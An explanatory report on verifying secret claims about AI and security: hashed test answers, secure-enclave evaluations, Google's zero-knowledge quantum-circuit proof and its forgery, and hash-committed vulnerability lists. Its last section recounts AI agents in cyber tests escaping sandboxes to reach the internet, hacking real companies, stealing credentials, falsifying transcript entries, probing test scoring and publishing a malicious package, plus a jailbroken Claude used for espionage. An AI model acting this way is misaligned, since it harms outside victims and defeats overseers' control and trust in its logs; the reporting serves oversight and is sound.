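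Hashing works only for questions with a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because two experts who word the same answer differently will produce different codes. Testers therefore can't use it when they ask a model to plan an experiment or explain why one failed, which is often what they most want to know. It also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests like the virology one that Anthropic used, because an attacker could hash each option and see which code matches.

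Attackers can guess exact answers too. If an attacker knows that an answer is one of a million candidates and each guess takes a tenth of a second, trying them all takes about 28 hours, and on average the attacker will succeed in half that time. Bricman recommends a hash function deliberately slowed so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor.

| Possible answers | Time to try all of them at a tenth of a second each | At one minute each |
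|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 3.2 years | 1,900 years |

The last column assumes a single core. An attacker who rented 1,000 cores could test a million answers in 17 hours for about $830, at five cents per core-hour. An honest tester pays the same price per guess but needs only one guess for each of the model's answers. Slow hashing therefore makes a large answer key expensive to crack, but an attacker could still crack a single valuable answer.

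AI models can reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. An attacker can ask a model to rank the million candidates by plausibility, and if the right one is among the first thousand, a single core finds it overnight even with the slow function. Bricman recognised this problem and had no complete defence, but replied that a model that ranks the right answer so highly already contains part of the answer. Even so, an attacker with ten plausible answers and no way to test them would gain a lot by learning which one is right.

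The same thing happens when a skeptical government runs the test honestly. Each match confirms that the model's answer is correct, so a partner who sees a model score 90% has 90% of the answer key. Reporting only the total would not prevent this because, as Bricman points out, a user could change one answer, run the test again and see whether the total fell. The codes protect the answers from people whose models don't know them, but the purpose of the test here is to show a partner that a dangerous model does.

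The result is also easy to fake, because a developer can run the test in private and report any score. A published score therefore persuades only those who already trust the developer. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day fix this.

A more basic objection is that the questions reveal too much. A beginner could learn what to work on from a list of the problems that experts consider decisive for making a weapon, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Bricman cites a captured al-Qaeda message in which the group said it had become interested in biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He suggests hiding the sensitive questions among many harmless ones. But if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% without answering any of them,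 or 10% by answering all of them and nothing else, so the decoys make the score harder to interpret. He also considered releasing the questions in stages, with correct answers unlocking the next batch. The first batch would still be public, and a model that could unlock the rest would be the most worrying kind for an attacker to have. Hashed answers are therefore better suited to moderately sensitive subjects than to the questions that would convince a skeptic that a model is dangerous.

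### Running a secret test on a secret model

Keeping both the questions and the answers private brings back the older problem that a test can't be run until someone brings the questions and the model together. If the tester sends its questions to the developer, the questions may end up in the next model's training data. If the developer sends its model to the tester, it risks losing a product that cost a great deal to build. They could give everything to a third party, but both would have to trust its staff and computers.

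A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read, can replace some of this trust. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory and to sign an attestation, which is a list of hashes identifying exactly what software is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a tester and a developer can use one:

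1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch the machine off, but no special view of what happens inside.
2. Each side checks the attestation against the software it expects. Ideally anyone can rebuild that software from its public source and confirm that the hashes match.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the tester uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
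4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and shuts down.

Reviewing the code is awkward because it may contain secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only commands from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The tester can then know that the developer's code won't copy the questions, without learning how the model works.

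A skeptic outside the two organisations can also use the attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that publishes a signed record linking the hash of a model and the hash of a test to the resulting score. A customer who later uses the model through another enclave can confirm that it is the same model that was tested. This would stop a developer from submitting a safer version than the one it sells.

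### How large the trials have been

The best-known trial with a government body was very small. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with the nonprofit OpenMined to run a test across their two organisations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for the secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the secret test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computer needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. The trial was a rehearsal of these procedures and put neither side's confidential material at risk.

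The Cambridge prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three public tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The enclave had no graphics chip, so the model produced fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, against about 200 on a normal AI server. Their headline estimate is that running the model on ordinary processors costs 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip, but that excludes the enclave, which raises the price per token to about 48 times as much. They expected enclaves with graphics chips to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times. Nvidia reports a slowdown below 5% for its H100 chip, which can run in an enclave.

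Google ran the first trials in which both sides had something to protect, and announced them in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Both trials tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one, the questions came from a reserve that no model had been exposed to, held by the testing consortium MLCommons. They covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. Staff at AVERI, an auditing organisation where Brundage works, decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other trial, using private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

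These trials showed that rival organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets, though not yet with their most valuable ones. The model was small and cheap and had been on sale for more than a year, although Google called it "frontier class". It ran on a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. The questions were meant to test whether the model would produce harmful content, not whether it could guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Trask and colleagues give neither the number of questions nor the scores, so readers cannot judge from the trials how dangerous the model was.

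They acknowledge three weaknesses in the security. AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code, because rebuilding the model with only public software would have taken Google too much engineering work. Outsiders could not rebuild an exact copy of the operating system and compare the hashes. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, so the company whose model was being tested also helped certify that the test was sealed.

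The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in recent Intel and AMD chips. With physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that sign attestations. Whoever owns the data centre has that access, and in these trials the owner was Google. Google had little reason to risk its reputation over some reserve questions, but a government testing a rival country's model could not assume the same of the data centre's owner. The two sides could put the machine in a building that neither controls and watch it together, much as inspectors seal nuclear equipment. Running the same test on several makes of chip would also make results harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues note that the secrets leak if any one of the enclaves is broken.

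Testers may also want to look inside the model, for example to check for knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a trial in which the policy organisation Pour Demain used UK AISI's open-source tools to study a model's internal activity in an enclave. This took 33% to 38% more computing, a modest increase for a test that is harder for a model to game.

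### What an attested score would prove

If the enclave works, a skeptical government can be confident that a specific model got the reported score on a specific hidden test. It still has to decide whether the test measures anything dangerous. A sender could exaggerate the danger by filling the test with textbook questions, and the attestation would still be genuine. The sender could also run ten tests and publish only the most alarming result, unless the rules required it to publish every run.

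Someone the skeptic trusts therefore has to read the questions. Two governments could each appoint a few cleared biologists to examine the test in a secure room, agree on a pass mark and have human experts take the test for comparison. The enclave would then run the approved version, identified by its hash, and the rest of each government would see only the scores. Perhaps a dozen people would see the questions, whereas running the test through a developer's website would also reveal them to the company. The model's answers could also stay inside the enclave if the biologists agreed beforehand on how to mark them automatically.

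No trial has yet combined these steps for a dangerous biology test on a leading model. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. That delay would be tolerable for a test planned months ahead, but two governments that began negotiating only after an alarming result would probably be in the same position as officials handling the bird-flu papers in early 2012.

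## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a quantum attack

An enclave protects a secret only as well as its chip does, but for some claims the sender can use a mathematical proof instead. On 30 March 2026, researchers from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation published a new estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. They withheld the design behind the estimate and published a zero-knowledge proof instead, meant to show that they had the design without revealing it. About two weeks later, a security company forged a more impressive proof, and by June a researcher in France had published a design much like Google's.

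### The size of the attack

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet use elliptic-curve cryptography. A user's private key is a very large number. The user's software computes the public key, a point on a curve, by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times (a shortcut makes this quick). No ordinary computer can work back from the public key to the private key in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one that large.

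*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) reports two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine hundreds of them into one reliable logical qubit, and the number of logical qubits largely determines how big the machine must be. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. It is slow on an error-corrected machine, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

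Either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the best earlier estimate. At about 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The machine could do half of the work before receiving the victim's public key, which leaves 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might have time to forge a signature and redirect the money.

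### Why Google kept the circuits back

The improvement was a better circuit, the list of gates that a quantum computer carries out. Craig Gidney found it at Google about a year before the announcement and planned to publish it as usual. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this time he met objections. He put the chance of a capable quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%, and some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography by then.

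Babbush and colleagues argued that saying nothing was risky too, because people who overestimate how large a quantum computer an attacker needs will put off switching to post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum attacks. They also worried that publishing a frightening figure without evidence could damage cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on public confidence. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, meant to give defenders a figure they could rely on without giving attackers anything to build from. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that Google consulted the US government first, and they urge other research teams to do the same. The decision to withhold the details reminded Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who worked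 out in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the answer.

### Proving without showing

Suppose a man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to his colour-blind friend, and he wants to convince her that they are different colours. She hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. He then tells her whether she swapped them. They repeat this 20 times, and he is right every time. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and his chance of getting all 20 right would be less than one in a million. She now knows that the balls differ, but not which is red and which is green.

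Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this idea mathematically in the 1980s. The test convinces the friend only because she chooses the swaps at random and in secret. If he knew them in advance, he could answer correctly all 20 times even if both balls were green.

Google could not hold a conversation like this with every reader, so it used a standard substitute called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. A hash function (the kind of scrambling function that can also protect a test's answer key) makes the random choices, and the prover cannot predict its output without running it.

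### Inside the checking program

An ordinary computer can test Google's circuits because the most expensive step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, is ordinary arithmetic. A quantum computer would do it for a vast number of inputs at once, but an ordinary one can still do it for one input at a time. Google wrote a program that runs this check:

1. The secret circuit goes into the program, whose source code is public.
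2. The program publishes a hash of the circuit, which pins down exactly which circuit it is testing.
3. It feeds the circuit's own bytes into another hash function to generate 9,024 test inputs.
4. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
5. It counts the qubits and gates and stops if they exceed the stated limits. For the smaller version, these are 1,175 qubits and an average of 2.7 million Toffoli gates.

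The program runs on a simulated processor called SP1. SP1 records the processor's state at every step and turns the record into equations that, in practice, can only be satisfied by following the program's instructions. It then compresses these into a proof a few hundred bytes long. Anyone can quickly check that this particular program ran to the end and see its output, but the circuit stays hidden.

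The rest of the estimate is a short calculation. A full attack takes 28 point additions, each of which also needs about 197,000 Toffoli gates to look up numbers in a table. For the smaller version, 28 times 2.9 million is about 81 million gates, within the claimed 90 million. The lookups need another 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191.

The proof covers only the addition, so readers have to accept this calculation on other grounds. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that an error elsewhere in the attack would go unnoticed, and that nobody has demonstrated 500,000-qubit hardware that performs as assumed. The company, which audits cryptography, also objected that outsiders could verify only the claim Google had chosen to make and could not examine the circuit for mistakes or improvements. It still advised all its clients to use post-quantum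 cryptography in new systems. Switching too late could expose private keys and years of stored messages, which is worse than wasting some money by switching too early. As with NATO's planning in December 2021, preparing was justified even though the warning was uncertain.

### What 9,024 tests establish

There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the program tests only a sample. If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a share *e* of inputs, it passes all 9,024 tests with probability (1 − *e*)^9024.

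| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 10^39 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 70 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300, or about 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 41% |

This holds only if the prover cannot choose the inputs. Nobody can pick Google's inputs directly, since they come from the circuit's own bytes. But a dishonest prover could add a pair of gates that flip a bit and flip it back, which would change the bytes, and therefore the tests, without changing what the circuit does. The prover could repeat this until a faulty circuit passed. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) calls this nonce hunting and describes how entrants in a circuit-design contest with the same kind of test could use it. A prover whose circuit is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would need about 8,300 attempts on average, which is easy. At an error rate of 1%, no computer could make enough attempts.

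Google therefore claimed only that its circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs. That is enough for an attacker because Shor's algorithm tolerates some errors. If each of the 28 additions separately had a 1% chance of spoiling the result, the attack would fail about a quarter of the time, and the attacker could run it again. Symbolic Software noted that the paper did not explain how errors build up over the 28 additions, but the answer makes little difference to the warning.

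### The forged proof

A proof that a program ran correctly does not show that the program itself is free of bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the security company exploited two bugs in Google's code.

Every gate in a circuit has a number that identifies its type. To save time, Google's program did not check that this number was valid. Trail of Bits found out-of-range numbers that made the processor skip the instruction that counts Toffoli gates but still carry out the gate. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as input and output, so a circuit could erase a bit. Quantum arithmetic must be reversible, so it cannot erase bits, and a compact circuit is much easier to write without that restriction.

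The first working forgery needed 1,288 qubits, which beat only one of Google's two circuits, so its creators reduced that to 1,164. The final proof reported 8.3 million total operations, less than half of Google's limit, and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer, yet the proof passed Google's verification. A Toffoli count of zero would have made any specialist suspicious, but the same trick could have produced a believable number.

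Google had patched the program by mid-April and issued new proofs for the same circuits. The forgery meant that the original proof had established only that Google had either a very good circuit or a way to fool the checking program, though it did not show that the estimate was wrong. Most readers ruled out the second possibility because they trusted Google, and the proof was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

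The company could find the bugs because Google had published the program with clear instructions. A government that received such a proof from a rival should insist on the same, and have its own engineers attack the program before relying on the result. (The proof has another weakness, which Babbush and colleagues pointed out themselves. It relies on elliptic curves, so the machine it warns about could forge it.)

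### How the secret came out

On 1 June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, released his code, so other researchers could check the figures without a zero-knowledge proof.

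A contest called ECDSA.Fail, run by the company Eigen Labs, had opened two days earlier. More than 100 people and their AI agents competed to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July they had reduced this product by 86% from the starting design, to less than half of Google's figure. Their task was easier than Google's, because one of the two points was an ordinary number known in advance. But Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to the form a real attack needs, and it still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits.

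| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

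The counting rules differ somewhat, so small gaps in the table mean little.

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and admitted that his team had not expected the secret to last the year. The most resource-intensive step in adding two points is a multiplication. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a better way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read that paper could "put two and two together", as Schrottenloher did.

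### Whether the announcement gave it away

Gidney thinks that proofs like this draw attention to what they hide. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he guessed that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He calls the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation worked on both. Gidney adds that knowing a solution exists can be a great help. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Bostrom would call the first effect an attention hazard and the second an idea hazard, and hiding the circuit removed neither. Google had also published upper limits on the number of qubits and gates, which gave competitors a target.

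However, the contest had barely begun, so it can't explain Schrottenloher's result. He was already an expert on the problem and had co-written an earlier paper on attacking elliptic curves with very few qubits (Ivezic, 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). A Chinese team published another design for part of the attack within days of Google's announcement, so it must have started work before then. The announcement probably led Schrottenloher to publish sooner, but given the published clue, he might well have found the circuits within a year or two anyway.

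Google's approach kept the circuits secret for 63 days longer than publishing everything would have, but probably not as long as silence would have. Neither difference mattered much, since no existing machine could run the attack. Gidney's third objection would matter more if one could, because criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concluded that "We should just publish openly", and Ivezic agrees, because companies can plan with more confidence around circuits that anyone can inspect.

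That conclusion fits this case better than it fits every secret. A zero-knowledge proof could work well for a software flaw that will be patched in a month. It suits a secret that must last for years less well, if other experts can rediscover it from published work. (Officials who warned of unpublished weaknesses in encryption that December had a similar choice to make.)

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

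Physicists have applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors might need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but measuring it closely would reveal its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

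The host country sends neutrons through the object towards a bank of detectors, which count those that get through. It secretly sets each detector's starting count beforehand so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If a warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a detector, the host starts that detector at 700, and if it would let 800 through, the host starts it at 200. With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see about 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about what is inside. If a dummy lets 450 through to the first detector, that detector's total is 1,150, which shows that the object is not a genuine warhead. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares this to laying a positive image over a negative.

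The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the dummy, so it must prepare two sets of detectors. The inspectors randomly choose which set goes behind the accepted warhead and which goes behind the other object. Half the time, a set made for the dummy will be behind the real warhead and expose the cheating. Over five rounds, a cheating host would go undetected about 3% of the time. Inspectors in the room can make the random choice themselves, whereas Google's readers had to leave it to a hash function.

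*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a later test of the method on metal cubes. The method can show that two objects match, but not that either is a weapon, so a fake will pass if it matches an accepted warhead that is also fake.

### Anthropic's sealed list of software flaws

A hash commitment is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof and proves much less. The holder of a secret document publishes its hash now and the document later. Anyone can then hash the document and confirm that it hasn't changed. As with hashed test answers, the secret is safe only if nobody can guess the text.

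In April 2026, Anthropic used hash commitments for software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of them still unpatched. For some of the most striking, including flaws in web browsers and operating systems, Anthropic published only a vague description and the hash of a report or a working attack. It promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's developers about the flaw.

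According to a footnote, the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, and "they could be empty". So in April the hashes gave a skeptic little reason to believe the claims. They did put Anthropic's reputation at stake, because it would be obvious if the company later failed to produce the documents. The flaws that developers had already patched were better evidence, because Carlini and colleagues could describe them in full. One had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and let anyone on the internet take over certain servers.

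By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had published a ledger of 7,349 hashes, one for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. It had told developers about 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and judged 94% real. Their reviews are much stronger evidence than the hashes, although Anthropic had hired the firms.

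Each ledger entry begins as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a note. This rule stops someone from sealing many claims and later opening only those that turned out to be true, which a single commitment can't prevent. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Anyone who needs to know when the company had a finding should look for an independent copy of the page.

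### Which AI claims a program can check

Google's method works for any claim that a program can test on a digital secret, such as the claim that an exploit works. The checking program would run the vulnerable software on a secret input and report whether the input took control of the software. Babbush and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of such proofs on flaws that were already public. However, the statement being proved would have to name the software, which would tell attackers where to look.

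A mathematical theorem is an even better fit, because software for checking formal proofs already exists. A company could use that software as its checking program to show that it has a proof of some alarming result about encryption without publishing the argument. As Google found, other mathematicians would then start looking for the proof.

Neither proof would show that an AI model had done the work. An expert could have written the exploit or given the model the crucial hint. To rule this out, the company would also have to prove every step of the model's computation, which would take vastly more computing power than running the model normally. An enclave could attest to the same thing with far less computing power, if the skeptic trusts the chip.

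In biology, a program can confirm that a secret file contains a DNA sequence and that screening software fails to flag it, but only laboratory work can show whether the resulting virus would infect anyone.

Uplift is even harder to prove this way because measuring it requires a trial in which only some participants get the model. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the testers had averaged the secret results correctly, but they could have invented the results or recruited novices who barely tried. A hash commitment to the pass mark and analysis plan, made before the trial, would help a little by preventing the testers from secretly changing either afterwards. A skeptical government would still need to watch the trial or run its own.

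No secret file can settle whether anyone intends to misuse a model or how likely they are to try. If a government had a recording of a terrorist group discussing such misuse, it could prove that the recording existed on a certain date. Its allies would still have to judge whether the speakers were genuine and meant what they said, as the Security Council did when Powell played his tapes.

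## Company reports of AI models breaking into real systems

When an AI model breaks into a real company's computers, nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic. The victim's logs record what the intruder did, and the developer's logs record which model did it and what the model wrote along the way. An account of a break-in is most believable when both sets of logs exist and match.

### A spying campaign without published traces

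In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model Claude to spy on companies and governments. The company said it detected the operation in mid-September, and that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into "a handful" of them. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

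Outsiders could check almost none of this. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' network addresses and file fingerprints, so that other organisations can search their own logs. A post on the security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had given no indicators, code or network recordings, although it had described the attackers' approach well enough for a capable hacker to copy. Anthropic blamed China but gave no evidence for this in its report, and the post asked why Chinese spies would use an American model when they had plenty of their own.

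Anthropic had some justification for withholding evidence. The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and publishing the rest might have shown them how Anthropic caught them. The closest it came to answering the criticism was a statement already in the report that it had shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. The day after publication, it also corrected its public summary, which had given the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The attack had actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

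Private sharing may have convinced the people who received the evidence, but Anthropic did not name the victims, so nobody else could check with them. Even the victims could have confirmed only the intrusions, because the estimate of how much work Claude did rests on Anthropic's logs. Anthropic's admission that Claude often exaggerated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them makes the report more believable, since a company trying only to advertise its model's power would have left that out.

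American politicians mostly took the report at face value. Senator Chris Murphy cited it as a reason to regulate AI urgently. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and the head of the company's red team, which attacks its models to find weaknesses, appeared in December.

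### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, which attributes it to an autonomous AI agent. The company had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which recorded more than 17,000 events. By then it had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

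OpenAI did not initially know that its agents were responsible for the breach either. According to the technical report it published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were misbehaving during a cybersecurity test. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account the agents had used. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

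This incident is unusually well corroborated. Hugging Face published its account before it knew who was responsible, so it could not have adjusted the account to fit OpenAI's. OpenAI said its models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a product made by the software company JFrog. JFrog's release notes are a third record, and Willison (2026) pointed out that they credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

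At first, OpenAI published much less than the victim, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23-page timeline of 27 July with the update OpenAI posted a day later. In that update, OpenAI (2026) named the JFrog product and disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other, unnamed services. In its far more detailed August report, OpenAI still identified one of those services only as "Organization 1".

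Outsiders could not have learned from Hugging Face's logs what OpenAI had missed. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an earlier run of the same test, and they let it continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI told them, but the account is easy to believe because the company had no reason to invent it.

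OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the incident on its premises for six days, though it set the scope and could redact their findings. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsifications they spotted were small experiments, but a developer's logs are less reliable as evidence if the model can alter them, so the victim's copy is more valuable. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's answers, but the researchers concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

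### Break-ins the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins. It told its testing partner and the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In each case, Anthropic's staff had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open.

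In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

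The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing, so a victim's silence is poor evidence that a model did no harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the companies. The PyPI case has the best outside support because PyPI's security system removed the package automatically and one of the affected systems belonged to a security company. PyPI and that company should both have records. Anthropic later released the transcript of that case and withheld the others to protect the victims.

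In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's first search had covered 141,006 test runs but not the set that included this break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the January break-in on 9 September.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures (failures of a model to behave as its developer intends), reasoning that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. After looking more closely, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with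 clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

At both companies, the first account of what the models did held up better than the first explanation of why they did it. Investigators can't determine why from a victim's logs, so someone independent has to read the developer's transcripts.

### Meta, Google and a shared tester

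Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, a story The Information published as an exclusive in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error like Anthropic's. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

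Bare confirmations like these are credible because they embarrass the company, but they give outsiders little to check. For example, the incident monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has two entries on the Meta case, both with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records that the model altered the other company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records that no damage occurred. Both could be true if the alterations were harmless, but a reader can't tell whether they were.

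The Meta, Google and Anthropic break-ins all happened in tests involving Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds OpenAI to the list, apparently for a separate incident, since OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The disclosures are good evidence that models from four companies can break into real systems, but weaker evidence that the companies independently failed to contain their models, because one contractor's mistake may explain several of the failures. Counting each disclosure separately would repeat the error analysts made with Curveball's hundred reports. Irregular's logs could help check the companies' accounts, though its reputation is also at stake.

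UK AISI, which has no model to sell and watched the tests itself, was a more neutral witness to another set of incidents. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a report from the institute a day later that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, after testers had deliberately given it access.

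Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that some lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while officials worked with the companies on secret safety measures. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

### What a shareable record needs

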